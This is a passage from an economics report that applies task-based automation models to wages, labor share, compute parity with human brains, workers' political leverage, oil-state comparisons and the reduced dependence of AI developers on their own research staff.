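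Two details make AI a plausible cause. The declines are concentrated in occupations where records of Claude use show that people mostly have AI do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist their own work. The gap also persists after excluding technology firms and computer occupations. But it shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. National surveys show a weaker version of the pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have isolated AI's effect.

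Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France found in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests other causes. But in the United States, young people's employment in less exposed jobs grew, so a general slump in youth hiring could not explain the gap there.

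The American adjustment also differs from the adjustment in the models, where wages fall until everyone has work. In the payroll data, base pay has hardly moved, and firms have mostly hired fewer beginners instead of dismissing people. Displacement could therefore grow for several years before it showed up in average wages.

### Why exposure is not the share of automated tasks

Exposure scores measure something different from Φ. The main score in the payroll study rates how susceptible each task is to language models. A task can score highly because AI makes it much faster, even if machines cannot do it without a person to direct and check the work. The scores also barely reflect what robots can do.

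Even a correct value of Φ would not show how many tasks machines actually do. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) treat exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as separate stages. In their model, a firm gives a task to AI only if AI is cheaper after accounting for the risk of errors, legal trouble and damage to the firm's reputation. For example, if a person does a task for $20 and AI does it for $5, but AI makes a serious mistake in 2 more of every 100 tasks and each mistake costs $1,000, the extra risk adds an average of $20 per task. AI then costs $25, so the person keeps the task.

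Benchmarks can also understate automation. A firm may redesign its work around what AI does well, or a person may correct the last few errors in a task that AI would fail alone. Employment can then fall while the measured success rate is still low, so it is risky to treat any single score as an upper or lower limit on automation. The tests do show that the set of tasks AI can do is growing quickly, at least for work on a computer.

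### Jobs that people reserve for people

People might keep some tasks for themselves even if machines become able to do them all. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They add a second share, Ψ, for the tasks that society allows machines to do, which can never exceed Φ, the share that machines are able to do. Wages then depend on Ψ even when machines can do every task (Φ = 1).

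The table applies the common formula to a fully automatable economy with 100 units of capital per worker, A = 1 and σ = 0.5.

| Share of tasks reserved for people (1 − Ψ) | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 101 | 1 | 1% |
| 1% | 101 | 1 | 1% |
| 2% | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| 5% | 87 | 19 | 22% |
| 10% | 55 | 31 | 55% |
| 20% | 22 | 19 | 86% |

Reserving 5% of tasks for people raises the wage nineteenfold and lowers output by about a seventh. But the reserve has to be large enough to employ the whole workforce while keeping labor scarce. Korinek and Suh's condition is that it must exceed L/(K+L), where L is labor and K is capital. That threshold is 1% in this example but 18% in their simulated economy, where each worker has only 4.6 units of capital. The work of judges, priests and lawmakers would make up far less than 18% of all tasks.

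The formula also makes every reserved task essential, so buyers cannot substitute something else. This may be true of court judgments if the law requires a human judge. But people who want furniture can buy a machine-made table, so a carpenter's wage depends on how much extra they will pay for a handmade one.

The economist Alex Imas, who with Moll argued against forecasts of explosive growth, expects that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more of their money on things they value partly because a person provides them. In experiments that Imas ran with Kristóf Madarász, people were willing to pay more for a good when others were barred from getting it. Human work has this kind of exclusivity, since a person's time is limited and a machine's output can be copied. The experiments are good evidence that people value exclusivity, but a company could also provide it by making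 only ten copies of something a machine designed.

Whether a premium for human-made goods could support a decent wage depends on how the premium changes as machines improve. Suppose a machine-made table costs $400 and buyers will pay 50% more for a human-made one, so a carpenter can charge $600. If automation cuts the machine-made table's price to $40, the carpenter can charge only $60 if the premium stays at 50%, but $240 if buyers will still pay $200 extra. Researchers can't tell which will happen from an experiment at today's prices. In either case, the premium could also grow if automation raises the incomes of enough buyers.

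Korinek and Suh describe two ways jobs reserved for people could later disappear. Machines might become so much better that keeping people in the job seems wrong. If AI judges were demonstrably fairer and more consistent, defendants would have a strong argument against being sentenced by an error-prone person. Machines might also become impossible to distinguish from people. A robot priest with more emotional intelligence than a human one could do the job perfectly, or add a few deliberate flaws so that people don't realize it is a machine.

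The first argument is strong where people care about the result, as in medicine or law, but much weaker where they value the human effort itself. Chess programs have beaten the best players for decades, and people still follow human championships. The second argument depends on enforcement. Governments could require sellers to disclose machine work, but the larger the premium for human work, the more a seller can earn by faking it. Live performance and care from someone the customer already knows would be harder to fake than writing, music or anything else delivered through a screen.

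### Signs that the list of human tasks is ending

In Korinek and Suh's model, the fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over each year can stay constant if there are always harder tasks left, but rises toward 100% if there is a hardest task. Researchers could look for this rise by retesting AI every year on the same broad list of tasks, including physical ones, and recording what share of the tasks it failed the previous year it can now do for less than the human wage.

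In early results from the Remote Labor Index, the best system's failure rate fell from 97.5% to 83.9% in a little over eight months, which is equivalent to automating about a fifth of the remaining projects each year. That is more than ten times the historical rate of 1.7% that Jones and Tonetti estimate for the whole economy. But one interval cannot show whether the rate is rising. The index also excludes physical work and does not require AI to be cheaper than a person.

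A fixed list of tasks would also miss work that did not exist when researchers drew it up, so they would need to record new kinds of work as they appeared and measure how many years passed before machines could do them. The strongest sign that the tasks only people can do were running out would be that delay shrinking steadily to almost nothing, in care work and construction as well as in offices, so that companies gave new work to machines from the start. If people still worked as judges, that would not count against this if only the law kept machines from doing their jobs.

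## What dates the models imply

Each of these models calculates a path of wages from an assumed path of automation and investment, and none predicts a date. Differences in the dates they imply may therefore reflect different assumptions about automation rather than different theories of wages. We can separate these two causes by running all the models with the same paths of automation.

On the historical path, machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, the average that Jones and Tonetti estimate for US private business since 1950. On the fast path, they take over 17% a year, close to the recent rate on the Remote Labor Index, where AI gained a fifth of the remaining projects per year. Both paths start at the end of 2026.

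The dates in the tables were calculated for this report, though the rows for Jones and Tonetti rely on their own simulations. The other calculations use the investment figures from Korinek and Suh, in which people save 56% of output and each unit of capital in an economy run by machines yields half a unit of output a year (A = 0.5). Labor starts with about 60 to 66% of income. The labor share counts as near zero once it is below 5%, and output counts as independent of people once a strike by the whole workforce would reduce it by less than 5%.

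### Automation at its historical pace

| Model | Wages peak (years from now) | Labor share near zero | Output no longer depends on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeira, simple version with σ = 1 | Never | 146 | Never |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo, new tasks keep pace | Never | Never | Never |
| Korinek and Suh, no hardest task | Never | Never | Never |
| Korinek and Suh, with a hardest task | 53 | 57 | 59 |
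| Restrepo, with a hardest task | By 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Jones and Tonetti | Never | About 200, or never | About 200, or never |

In the first three rows, people always keep some essential tasks. In Zeira's simple version, labor's share of income equals people's share of tasks, so it shrinks by 1.7% a year. The Acemoglu and Restrepo row assumes that new human tasks equal to 1% of all tasks appear each year, just enough to replace those that machines take. In Korinek and Suh's version without a hardest task, wages eventually grow by 3.4% a year and labor's share of income settles at 52%.

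The version with a hardest task starts at the same pace, but machines then take over the same number of tasks each year instead of the same fraction of those remaining. If they take over 1.7% of today's human tasks every year, they finish in about 59 years, around 2085. Wages rise thirteenfold by year 53, then fall within six years to about a third of their starting level. Half a century of rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that wages would not fall later.

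Automation since 1950 looks more like the version without a hardest task. By Jones and Tonetti's estimates, machines took over about 0.9% of all tasks a year between 1950 and 1975 but 0.4% a year after 2000, while the share of remaining tasks they took over each year stayed roughly constant. However, these estimates come from ChatGPT, and they cannot show whether there is a hardest task that machines have yet to reach.

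Scarce resources could bring the date forward even if machines never learn to do every task. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of this case, wages collapse after 25 years.

### Automation ten times as fast

| Model | Wages peak (years from now) | Labor share near zero | Output no longer depends on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeira, simple version with σ = 1 | Never | 15 | Never |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo, new tasks at the old pace | Possible dip | Never | Never |
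| Korinek and Suh, no hardest task | Never | 16 | Never |
| Korinek and Suh, with a hardest task | 1 to 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Restrepo, with a hardest task | Never, for total wages | 11 to 16 | 11 to 16 |
| Jones and Tonetti | Never | Under 40, or never | Under 40, or never |

Labor's share of income falls close to zero within about 15 years in most of the models, but their wage predictions differ. In the version of Korinek and Suh's model without a hardest task, wages grow by about 2% a year while labor's share vanishes. In the version with a hardest task, wages reach their floor in less than five years, and machines can do every task in six.

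New tasks limit labor's decline in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. If they keep appearing at the old pace, people's share of tasks falls from 60% but levels off at 6%, and so does the labor share. This outcome requires people to remain better than machines at each new task for about six years on average, compared with about 59 years on the historical path.

On the fast path in Restrepo's model, people know after six years how to automate every task, but they don't yet have enough compute to do it. Total wages keep rising until they have enough. On the historical path, compute would be plentiful long before anyone knew how to automate the last task.

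The under-40 figure for Jones and Tonetti is an upper limit. Their fastest simulation starts with automation at about 4% a year, a quarter of the fast path's pace. The pace in their model, as in Zeira's, depends on research and costs, so nobody can simply set it to 17%.

The saving rate strongly affects wages on the fast path. If people save 30% of output instead of 56%, wages in the version without a hardest task start falling in the first year and reach their floor after about seven years.

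### How the answer depends on the return on capital

With Korinek and Suh's parameters, labor's share of income goes to zero if automation runs faster than 9% a year, and wages collapse if it runs faster than 18%. The historical pace is far below both thresholds, while the fast path is just below the higher one. Both thresholds depend on A, the annual return on capital before subtracting the 10% of capital that wears out each year.

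| A | Net return on capital | Thresholds, per year | Historical pace (1.7%) | Fast pace (17%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 75% | 18% and 36% | Labor keeps 71% of income | Labor keeps 3% |
| 0.50 | 40% | 9% and 18% | Labor keeps 52% | Wages rise, labor share goes to zero |
| 0.25 | 15% | 2.8% and 5.5% | Labor keeps 14% | Wages collapse |
| 0.20 | 10% | 1.5% and 3% | Wages rise, labor share goes to zero | Wages collapse |
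| 0.17 | 7% | 0.8% and 1.5% | Wages collapse | Wages collapse |

A lower return hurts workers because it slows the growth of capital. Wages collapse on the fast path if the net return is below 38%, and even at the historical pace if it is below about 7.4%, a normal return for a business today. The result that automation at the historical pace is safe for workers therefore depends on machines being much more productive in an automated economy than they are now.

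These thresholds describe the long run. When automation is only slightly faster than the threshold, wages may rise for some time before they fall, so we cannot tell from the table when a collapse would come. If there is a hardest task, wages collapse in every row.

### When machines will match human brains

In Restrepo's model, labor's share of income depends on how the total compute of machines compares with that of people. Restrepo puts all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Rounding the population up to ten billion gives 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ operations a second for all human brains, so machines are behind by a factor of 10⁵ to 10⁷. The time until they catch up is:

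years to parity = ln(gap) / ln(growth factor per year)

If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, parity takes about 13 to 18 years. At 4.6-fold, it takes about eight to 11.

However, the starting figure is out of date because Restrepo cites an estimate from early 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. Each H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so the total is about 3 × 10²² operations a second. Epoch AI's estimate dates from January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

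Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock at the end of 2026 is about 36 million H100-equivalents, or 7 × 10²² operations a second. It would reach 94 million a year later, close to the 100 million that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects for then. The gap between machines and brains is now a factor of about 1,400 to 140,000.

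| Growth per year | Years to parity from Restrepo's figure | Years to parity from the 2026 stock | Date of parity, from the 2026 stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49-fold | 29 to 40 | 18 to 30 | 2045 to 2057 |
| 2.5-fold | 13 to 18 | 8 to 13 | 2035 to 2040 |
| 4.6-fold | 8 to 11 | 5 to 8 | 2032 to 2035 |

The 2.5-fold row is the best guide to raw computing power if current trends continue. *Trends in AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports this figure for the capacity of chips sold each quarter, but the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate if sales keep growing this fast. The 4.6-fold figure measures how much work AI agents could do on the available chips, and it has grown faster than raw operations largely because newer chips suit that work better. It can't be compared directly with a count of operations in the brain because the units differ.

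Growth has been slowing. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and it tripled in 2025. Some evidence suggests that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

Sustaining 2.5-fold annual growth would also be very expensive. A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year, so spending would have to grow about 1.7-fold a year. That amounts to a 60-fold increase for parity in eight years and an 800-fold increase for parity in 13. If the chips added in 2026 cost about $160 billion, a rough figure based on Epoch AI's price for an H100, an 800-fold increase would take annual spending to around $130 trillion, about as much as current world output. That would be possible only if AI had already made the economy much larger. The 1.49-fold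 row shows roughly what happens if spending stays flat and only the chips improve.

### Why brain-equivalents can mislead

Machines that matched people in computing power would still need know-how, and robots for physical tasks, to do all human work. Even if they had both, labor could receive up to half of all income at parity under Restrepo's formula. Its share would fall below 5% only when machines had 19 times as much compute as people, which would take about three more years if compute grew 2.5-fold a year. This calculation gives the 11 to 16 years in the table for the fast path.

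A machine may need far less compute for a job than a brain uses, as is already true of arithmetic. The brain also spends much of its capacity on things that employers do not pay for. Only about a tenth of the world's brainpower is at work at any moment, because a 40-hour week is about a quarter of all hours and fewer than half of all people have jobs. Counting only that tenth brings parity forward by two and a half years.

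The compute needed to do a job also keeps falling as software improves. The price of AI work at a given level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, though part of that drop comes from cheaper chips. If the compute needed for every human job fell tenfold a year while the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, machines would close the gap in two to four years.

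Other jobs, such as those that rely on vision and movement, may need much more compute than a brain has. AI systems may also need many attempts and checks to match a careful person's reliability. At 2.5-fold annual growth, each tenfold increase in the compute needed delays parity by two and a half years, so a job that needs a thousand times a brain's compute would reach parity seven or eight years later than a job that needs only as much as a brain has.

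Developers also need many of their chips to train new models and do research, so they will not use all of them to replace workers. In Restrepo's efficient economy, research gets compute first. The parity dates therefore give a rough idea of when compute might stop protecting wages, but they are a poor guide to when any particular job will disappear.

### Current forecasts

Many forecasters expect automation to be faster than the fast path. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Life after work*, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate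 on Patel's podcast, also in November. Erdil also saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

These forecasts are about different events. An AI that outperforms every expert could still lack the robots, factories and legal permission to do most physical work, so Patel's date could be right even if full automation came ten years later. Hinton's range of five to 20 years from May 2023, which Korinek and Suh used for their scenarios, runs from 2028 to 2043 and includes both dates.

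Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still do about 18% of tasks. For each date, the table shows how fast machines would have to take over those tasks for people's share to fall to 1%, which is close to full automation.

| People's share of tasks falls to 1% | Remaining tasks automated each year |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 51% |
| By mid-2040 | 19% |
| By the late 2190s | 1.7% |

Erdil's median is therefore roughly the fast path, at more than ten times the historical pace. For full automation to come by 2030, machines would have to take over half of the remaining tasks every year, and wages in Korinek and Suh's model would collapse at any plausible return on capital.

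Most of the spread in dates comes from how fast machines learn the last human tasks. If there is a hardest task, moving from the historical to the fast path brings full automation forward from about 2085 to 2032. Without a hardest task, full automation never arrives. The hundredfold uncertainty about the brain's computing power shifts the date of parity by only five years at current growth. The return on capital and σ strongly affect wages before full automation, but in Korinek and Suh's model they cannot prevent wages from collapsing once machines can do everything.

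The disagreement about speed is mostly about how much recent progress will carry over to other work. Patel changed position largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof. If the same methods work for managing a building site or caring for a patient, the historical pace is nearly irrelevant. But if each kind of work needs its own data, machines and permits, 2040 could be too early, even though AI already outperforms people in many fields.

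## Whether being needed for production restrains those who hold power

Workers lose income when labor's share falls, and they could also lose political power if the economy stopped depending on their work. Governments and companies may treat people well partly because they need their labor, taxes and consent. If AI ended that need, AI developers and the governments allied with them would have less reason to care what anyone else wanted.

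### The argument from dependence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people keep economies and states in line with human interests in two ways. Some of their influence is explicit, as when they vote, strike or boycott. The rest is implicit, because an institution that runs on human work has to keep people fed, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence may matter more for states, and that people overlook it because "we have never seen its absence."

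A state funded by taxes on workers gains when they become more productive, so it has a reason to build schools. Kulveit and colleagues think this helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies within two generations. A state also needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, and officials and judges, who use their own judgment in applying the law. AI could replace all of these people, and the state could fund itself by taxing AI companies' profits. Firms and states would replace people because those that didn't would fall behind, so this could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling.

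*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption may not hold, because a long decline in human influence would give people years to resist while they still had some power.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives two reasons why powerful organizations care about ordinary people: people bring in revenue, and they can threaten an organization's hold on power. The title refers to the "resource curse," the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine do not think a preference for human workers would prevent such neglect. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but a state that no longer needed educated workers would have no economic reason to pay for schools.

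David Autor is more concerned with how citizens see one another. In the *Issues in Science and Technology* podcast interview *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, he says working people are both contributors, who pay taxes and make things, and claimants, who expect roads, security and civil liberties in return. If a couple of companies earned all the money, they could question anyone else's right to it. Autor calls this "a democracy problem" and thinks it would arise even if everyone had plenty of income.

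Amodei, the head of a leading AI developer, shares the concern. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracy's implicit social contract may stop working if the population loses its economic leverage. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US GDP, a share worth about $600 billion today. Elon Musk already had about $700 billion when Amodei was writing, and Amodei expects AI to create personal fortunes in the trillions.

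For now, AI companies depend heavily on the rest of society. People outside these companies build their data centers, make their chips, run the power grid and earn most of the money that customers spend on AI. Task models are one way to measure this dependence.

### What a general strike would cost

Nottingham observes that the only chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* is based on Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, in which labor's share of income collapses. But labor's share is a worse measure of how much an economy needs its workers than the withdrawal loss, which is the fraction of output lost when they stop working.

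The table is an original calculation that applies the common formula to an economy with ten units of capital, one unit of labor, A = 1 and σ = 0.5. It was made for this report.

| Share of automated tasks (Φ) | Wage | Labor share | Output lost if half of workers stop | Output lost if nine in ten stop | Output lost if all stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.7 | 65% | 39% | 85% | 100% |
| 90% | 1.2 | 11% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
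| 99% | 1.0 | 9% | 5% | 8% | 100% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 9% | 5% | 8% | 9% |

Between 70% and 90% automation, wages and the labor share fall steeply, but a strike by all workers would still stop production. Between 90% and 100%, wages and the labor share hardly change, while the loss from such a strike falls from all output to 9%. Workers can therefore become poor long before they lose the power to halt production. They can then lose that power quickly, with little further change in wages as a warning.

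In practice the power weakens earlier, because as automation rises, a strike has to be almost unanimous to be effective. To cut output in half, 61% of workers would have to strike at 70% automation, 90% at 90% automation, and 99.9% at 99% automation. At 99% automation, a government could keep half of the economy running if little more than one worker in a thousand kept working.

The output lost in a strike also depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If nine in ten workers stop working with 90% of tasks automated, output falls by 76% when σ is 0.3 and by 31% when it is 0.7. Published estimates are compatible with both values, so the damage a large strike would do in a mostly automated economy is quite uncertain.

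Workers who bargained together could also turn this power into income. Suppose one union represented all workers at 90% automation. The owners of capital would produce nothing without workers, workers would produce 1 unit without capital, and together they would produce 11. If the two sides split the gain from cooperating equally, workers would get 6 units, or 55% of income, instead of the 11% they get when they compete for jobs. At full automation, owners can produce 10 units alone and workers 1, so there is no gain to split and the union gets its members nothing extra.

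### Why workers might be unable to use this power

A general strike is hard to organize because it rewards people who break it. At 90% automation, if half of the workforce stopped working, the wage of those still working would rise from 1.2 to 3.9. If nine in ten stopped, it would rise to about 31, or 25 times the original wage. Strikers would also need savings to live on, and because workers had together been earning only 11% of national income, their savings would be small compared with those of the owners they were trying to outlast.

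The table also assumes that every worker can do every remaining human task. In Korinek and Suh's example with unequal skills, machines can do 90% of tasks and have overtaken 80% of workers. By the same formulas, output would fall by only 5% if that 80% stopped working, but to zero if the other 20% did. Most people would have lost their leverage while a minority kept a great deal. That minority would also earn 36 times as much as the rest, which might make them poor allies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that where bottlenecks are severe, most of the gains could go to whoever still has scarce skills.

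Poor substitutes would weaken a strike as well. Machines that do the last tasks badly might normally sit unused because people are cheaper, but owners could use them in an emergency. Suppose machines are a tenth as productive as people in the last 10% of tasks. Employers would still hire people for all of that work, and wages would be the same as in the table, but a strike by everyone would cut output by 38% instead of stopping it entirely. If machines were only a hundredth as productive as people, output would fall by 75%. Workers' leverage depends on what machines could do during a strike, which employment records would not show. Tracking it would require testing AI on work that people still do, even at costs no employer would normally pay.

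A warehouse of spare parts or a few months of fuel can keep production going through a short strike, and a bridge stands for years without maintenance. The formula describes output once such reserves have run out. A strike by workers who produce something that nobody can store, such as electricity or medical care, has an immediate effect even if they are a small part of the labor force.

Those who hold power may also need much less than the whole economy. A developer that controlled its own data centers, power plants, chip factories and robots could keep operating through a strike that closed every restaurant and school. What Restrepo calls supplementary work gives people jobs but little leverage, because output can keep growing without more of it. The developer's withdrawal loss could therefore approach zero while society's was still large. To become this independent, the developer would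 need automation of mines, factories and construction sites as well as software, and that physical automation is probably much further off than automating office work.

### Does oil wealth weaken democracy?

If dependence on workers restrains governments, governments that don't depend on workers should behave worse. The best-known test of this comes from oil-rich countries. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it gets most of its income from a resource rather than from taxing its people. In theory, its rulers can keep taxes low, buy support with public money and ignore demands for a say in how they govern.

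Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) disputes the evidence for this theory. Earlier studies mostly compared countries with one another over short periods, but countries with oil differ from those without it in many other ways. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to prevent democracy.

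*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalyzed the same data and found that the result holds only until the 1970s. Most of the earlier years provide little evidence about oil's effect, because no country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. By 2006, 49 countries did. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democracies more than twice as often as countries with it. The difference was fivefold when Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers.

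Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments taking control of oil income. A few international companies had kept most of the profits until a wave of nationalizations in the 1970s. They also object to Haber and Menaldo's observation that most resource-dependent countries eventually became more democratic, because other countries did too and made much more progress than the oil producers. This is a strong objection, since measuring oil's effect requires a comparison with countries that don't have it.

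The evidence since 1980 therefore favors the theory, but it concerns whether autocracies become democracies and is less informative about whether an established democracy would decay if it stopped needing its workers. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest bureaucracy before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per person.

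Drago and Laine suggest watching how much of a government's revenue comes from AI companies. By their figures, oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the five poorest countries in the world. The shares are similar even though the countries are very different, which suggests that the share is a poor warning sign on its own. Politics can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to resources. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll trace the fragility of democracy in Guyana, which recently became an oil producer, to winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided country.

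The comparison with oil suggests that the usual remedy, taxing AI and sharing the proceeds, could itself hinder democracy. Oil seems to have hindered democracy once governments, rather than private companies, received the income. A government that lived on AI taxes could give its citizens money without needing to tax them. Norway's experience suggests that sharing the proceeds can work if strong democratic institutions are already in place.

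The comparison with oil states may also understate the danger. Even the rulers of a very rich oil state need people to serve as soldiers and officials, and most expect the oil to run out eventually, which gives them a reason to develop other industries. AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, and it would not run out.

### Being needed and having rights

Many people in history were essential to production and had almost no rights. Plantations depended entirely on enslaved people, and feudal lords on serfs. Drago and Laine themselves cite the historian Ian Morris, who finds that nearly all farming societies were strict hierarchies, although they could not have survived without their farmers. Being needed helps people only if they can withhold their work, and landowners used force to prevent that. Workers gained more power in industrial economies partly because those economies needed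 educated people who could think for themselves and move to another employer.

Some people also have rights without being needed for production. Retired people vote, collect pensions and can sue their governments. Autor thinks this is because the public believes they have earned their support, whereas Americans of working age who don't work get little respect. Children have never worked for their support, and Autor thinks society invests too little in them. These examples only show that rights can survive without work in societies where most adults do work, expect to grow old and care about their own children. No country has yet tested whether rights would last if almost nobody's work were needed.

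Oman and Equatorial Guinea suggest that the power to threaten a ruler can protect people even when the ruler does not need their labor. Both countries had oil and gas income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea were still at 109 per thousand. Drago and Laine, who take the comparison from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, report that credible threats of revolt pushed most of the Gulf monarchies, and especially Oman, to build welfare states. They doubt that such threats would work against a government with advanced AI, which could detect a revolt early and put it down with drones.

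### Votes, ownership, law and force

If elections keep their power, people could vote themselves a share of what machines produce. *Growth, Income Distribution and Policy Implications of Automation* (Atolia, Holland and Kreamer, 2023) adds such votes to a task model. Workers own no capital but form the majority, so they choose the capital taxes and basic income that suit them best. In the long run they choose somewhat higher capital taxes, but during the transition they choose lower ones, because faster investment raises both their wages and their future basic income.

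Owners benefit more from this policy than the workers who chose it. In the paper's main example, with taxes fixed, automation benefits workers as much as a 25% rise in consumption would, and owners as much as a 58% rise would. When workers set the taxes, the figures are 26% and 85%. Inequality can therefore grow even under uncorrupted majority rule.

The model assumes that workers' votes decide policy however little workers contribute to production, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. As labor's share of income falls, the vote becomes more valuable to workers, and owners gain more from weakening it. In the fully automated economy in the table, for example, a 10% tax on capital income would double workers' incomes. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that AI's need for capital has already increased the technology sector's interest in regulatory capture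 (control over the agencies meant to regulate it).

Competition between countries could also limit what voters can demand. Drago and Laine warn that a country taxing AI to fund a basic income might fall behind one that invested the money in more AI. The risk is greatest when machines produce nearly everything, because growth then depends almost entirely on the share of output used to build more machines.

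Spreading ownership of capital would give people a claim to income that doesn't depend on work or on each year's budget. Autor proposes giving everyone some capital at birth, which would pay them more if capital gained value at labor's expense and would give them votes over how companies use it. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. Autor thinks there are about 20 years to prepare. That would be enough time on the historical path of automation but too long on the fast path, where machines could do every task in six years if there is a hardest task. In that case, governments would have to give capital to adults as well as newborns.

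Amodei supports progressive taxation and says that AI companies should stay out of political alliances. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Such pledges are a weak protection, because the concern is what would happen if nobody could enforce them. Taxes and shares are stronger, but they depend on courts and officials that the owners cannot overrule.

Courts, in turn, depend on who would enforce their decisions. The withdrawal loss does not capture this dependence. Soldiers and police are a small part of the workforce and produce little of what national accounts measure, but a government can fall if they refuse its orders. Drago and Laine give an ancient example of how much the technology of force can matter. Bronze was scarce, so small elites in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power and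 wealth then became less concentrated.

AI could reverse that change before or after it automates the economy. If machines took over policing and war first, a government could force people to do the remaining essential tasks, as slaveholders did, and threatening to strike would give workers little power even at 70% automation. If AI automated the economy first, while people still staffed the army, police and courts, voters could tax the owners of machines long after production had stopped depending on human work.

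## When AI developers could do without their own staff

An AI developer depends on far fewer kinds of work than a whole economy does. Its employees choose research directions, write code, run experiments and monitor training runs, and they do nearly all of this on a computer. AI could take over this work while people still did most nursing and construction. The staff could therefore lose their influence over what the company builds long before a general strike stopped being a threat.

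*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how AI research could speed up without the rest of the economy doing so. AI would only have to get better at the skills that improve AI, such as making training more efficient. Computers can check the results of much of this work, so AI may learn it faster than other work.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses METR's tests to estimate how fast AI could replace research staff at AI developers. Each time AI's time horizon doubles, it takes over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. With a doubling every 131 days, people's share of research tasks would shrink by about 92% a year. Even at the low end of Tadepalli's ranges, it would shrink by 56% a year, compared with 1.7% a year for the economy since 1950. These rates are probably too high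 for a real laboratory, because much of a researcher's job is deciding what to do, which METR's tests mostly leave out.

### A task model of AI research

Tadepalli applies the common formula to research inside a developer. Φ becomes the share of research tasks that AI can do, and L the number of researchers. AI labor, Q, takes the place of capital. It is measured in researchers, and it depends on how much compute the developer uses to run AI systems and how efficiently they use it. The amount of research work, R, is:

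R = [ Φ^(1/σ) · Q^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−Φ)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Once Φ passes Q/(Q+L), R is simply L + Q, as after the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model.

The table shows the staff's withdrawal loss, here the fraction of research work lost when researchers leave. The figures are for an assumed 100 units of AI labor per researcher and a σ of 0.61, Tadepalli's main value.

| Share of research tasks AI can do (Φ) | Half of researchers leave | 95% leave | 99% leave | All leave |
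|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| 90% | 24% | 82% | 95% | 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% | 23% | 100% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1% | 1% |

At 99% automation, a developer with 1,000 researchers could lose 990 of them and still get 77% of the research done, provided the ten who stayed could do all the remaining human tasks. If all 1,000 walked out, research would stop, but the company could prevent that by keeping ten of them.

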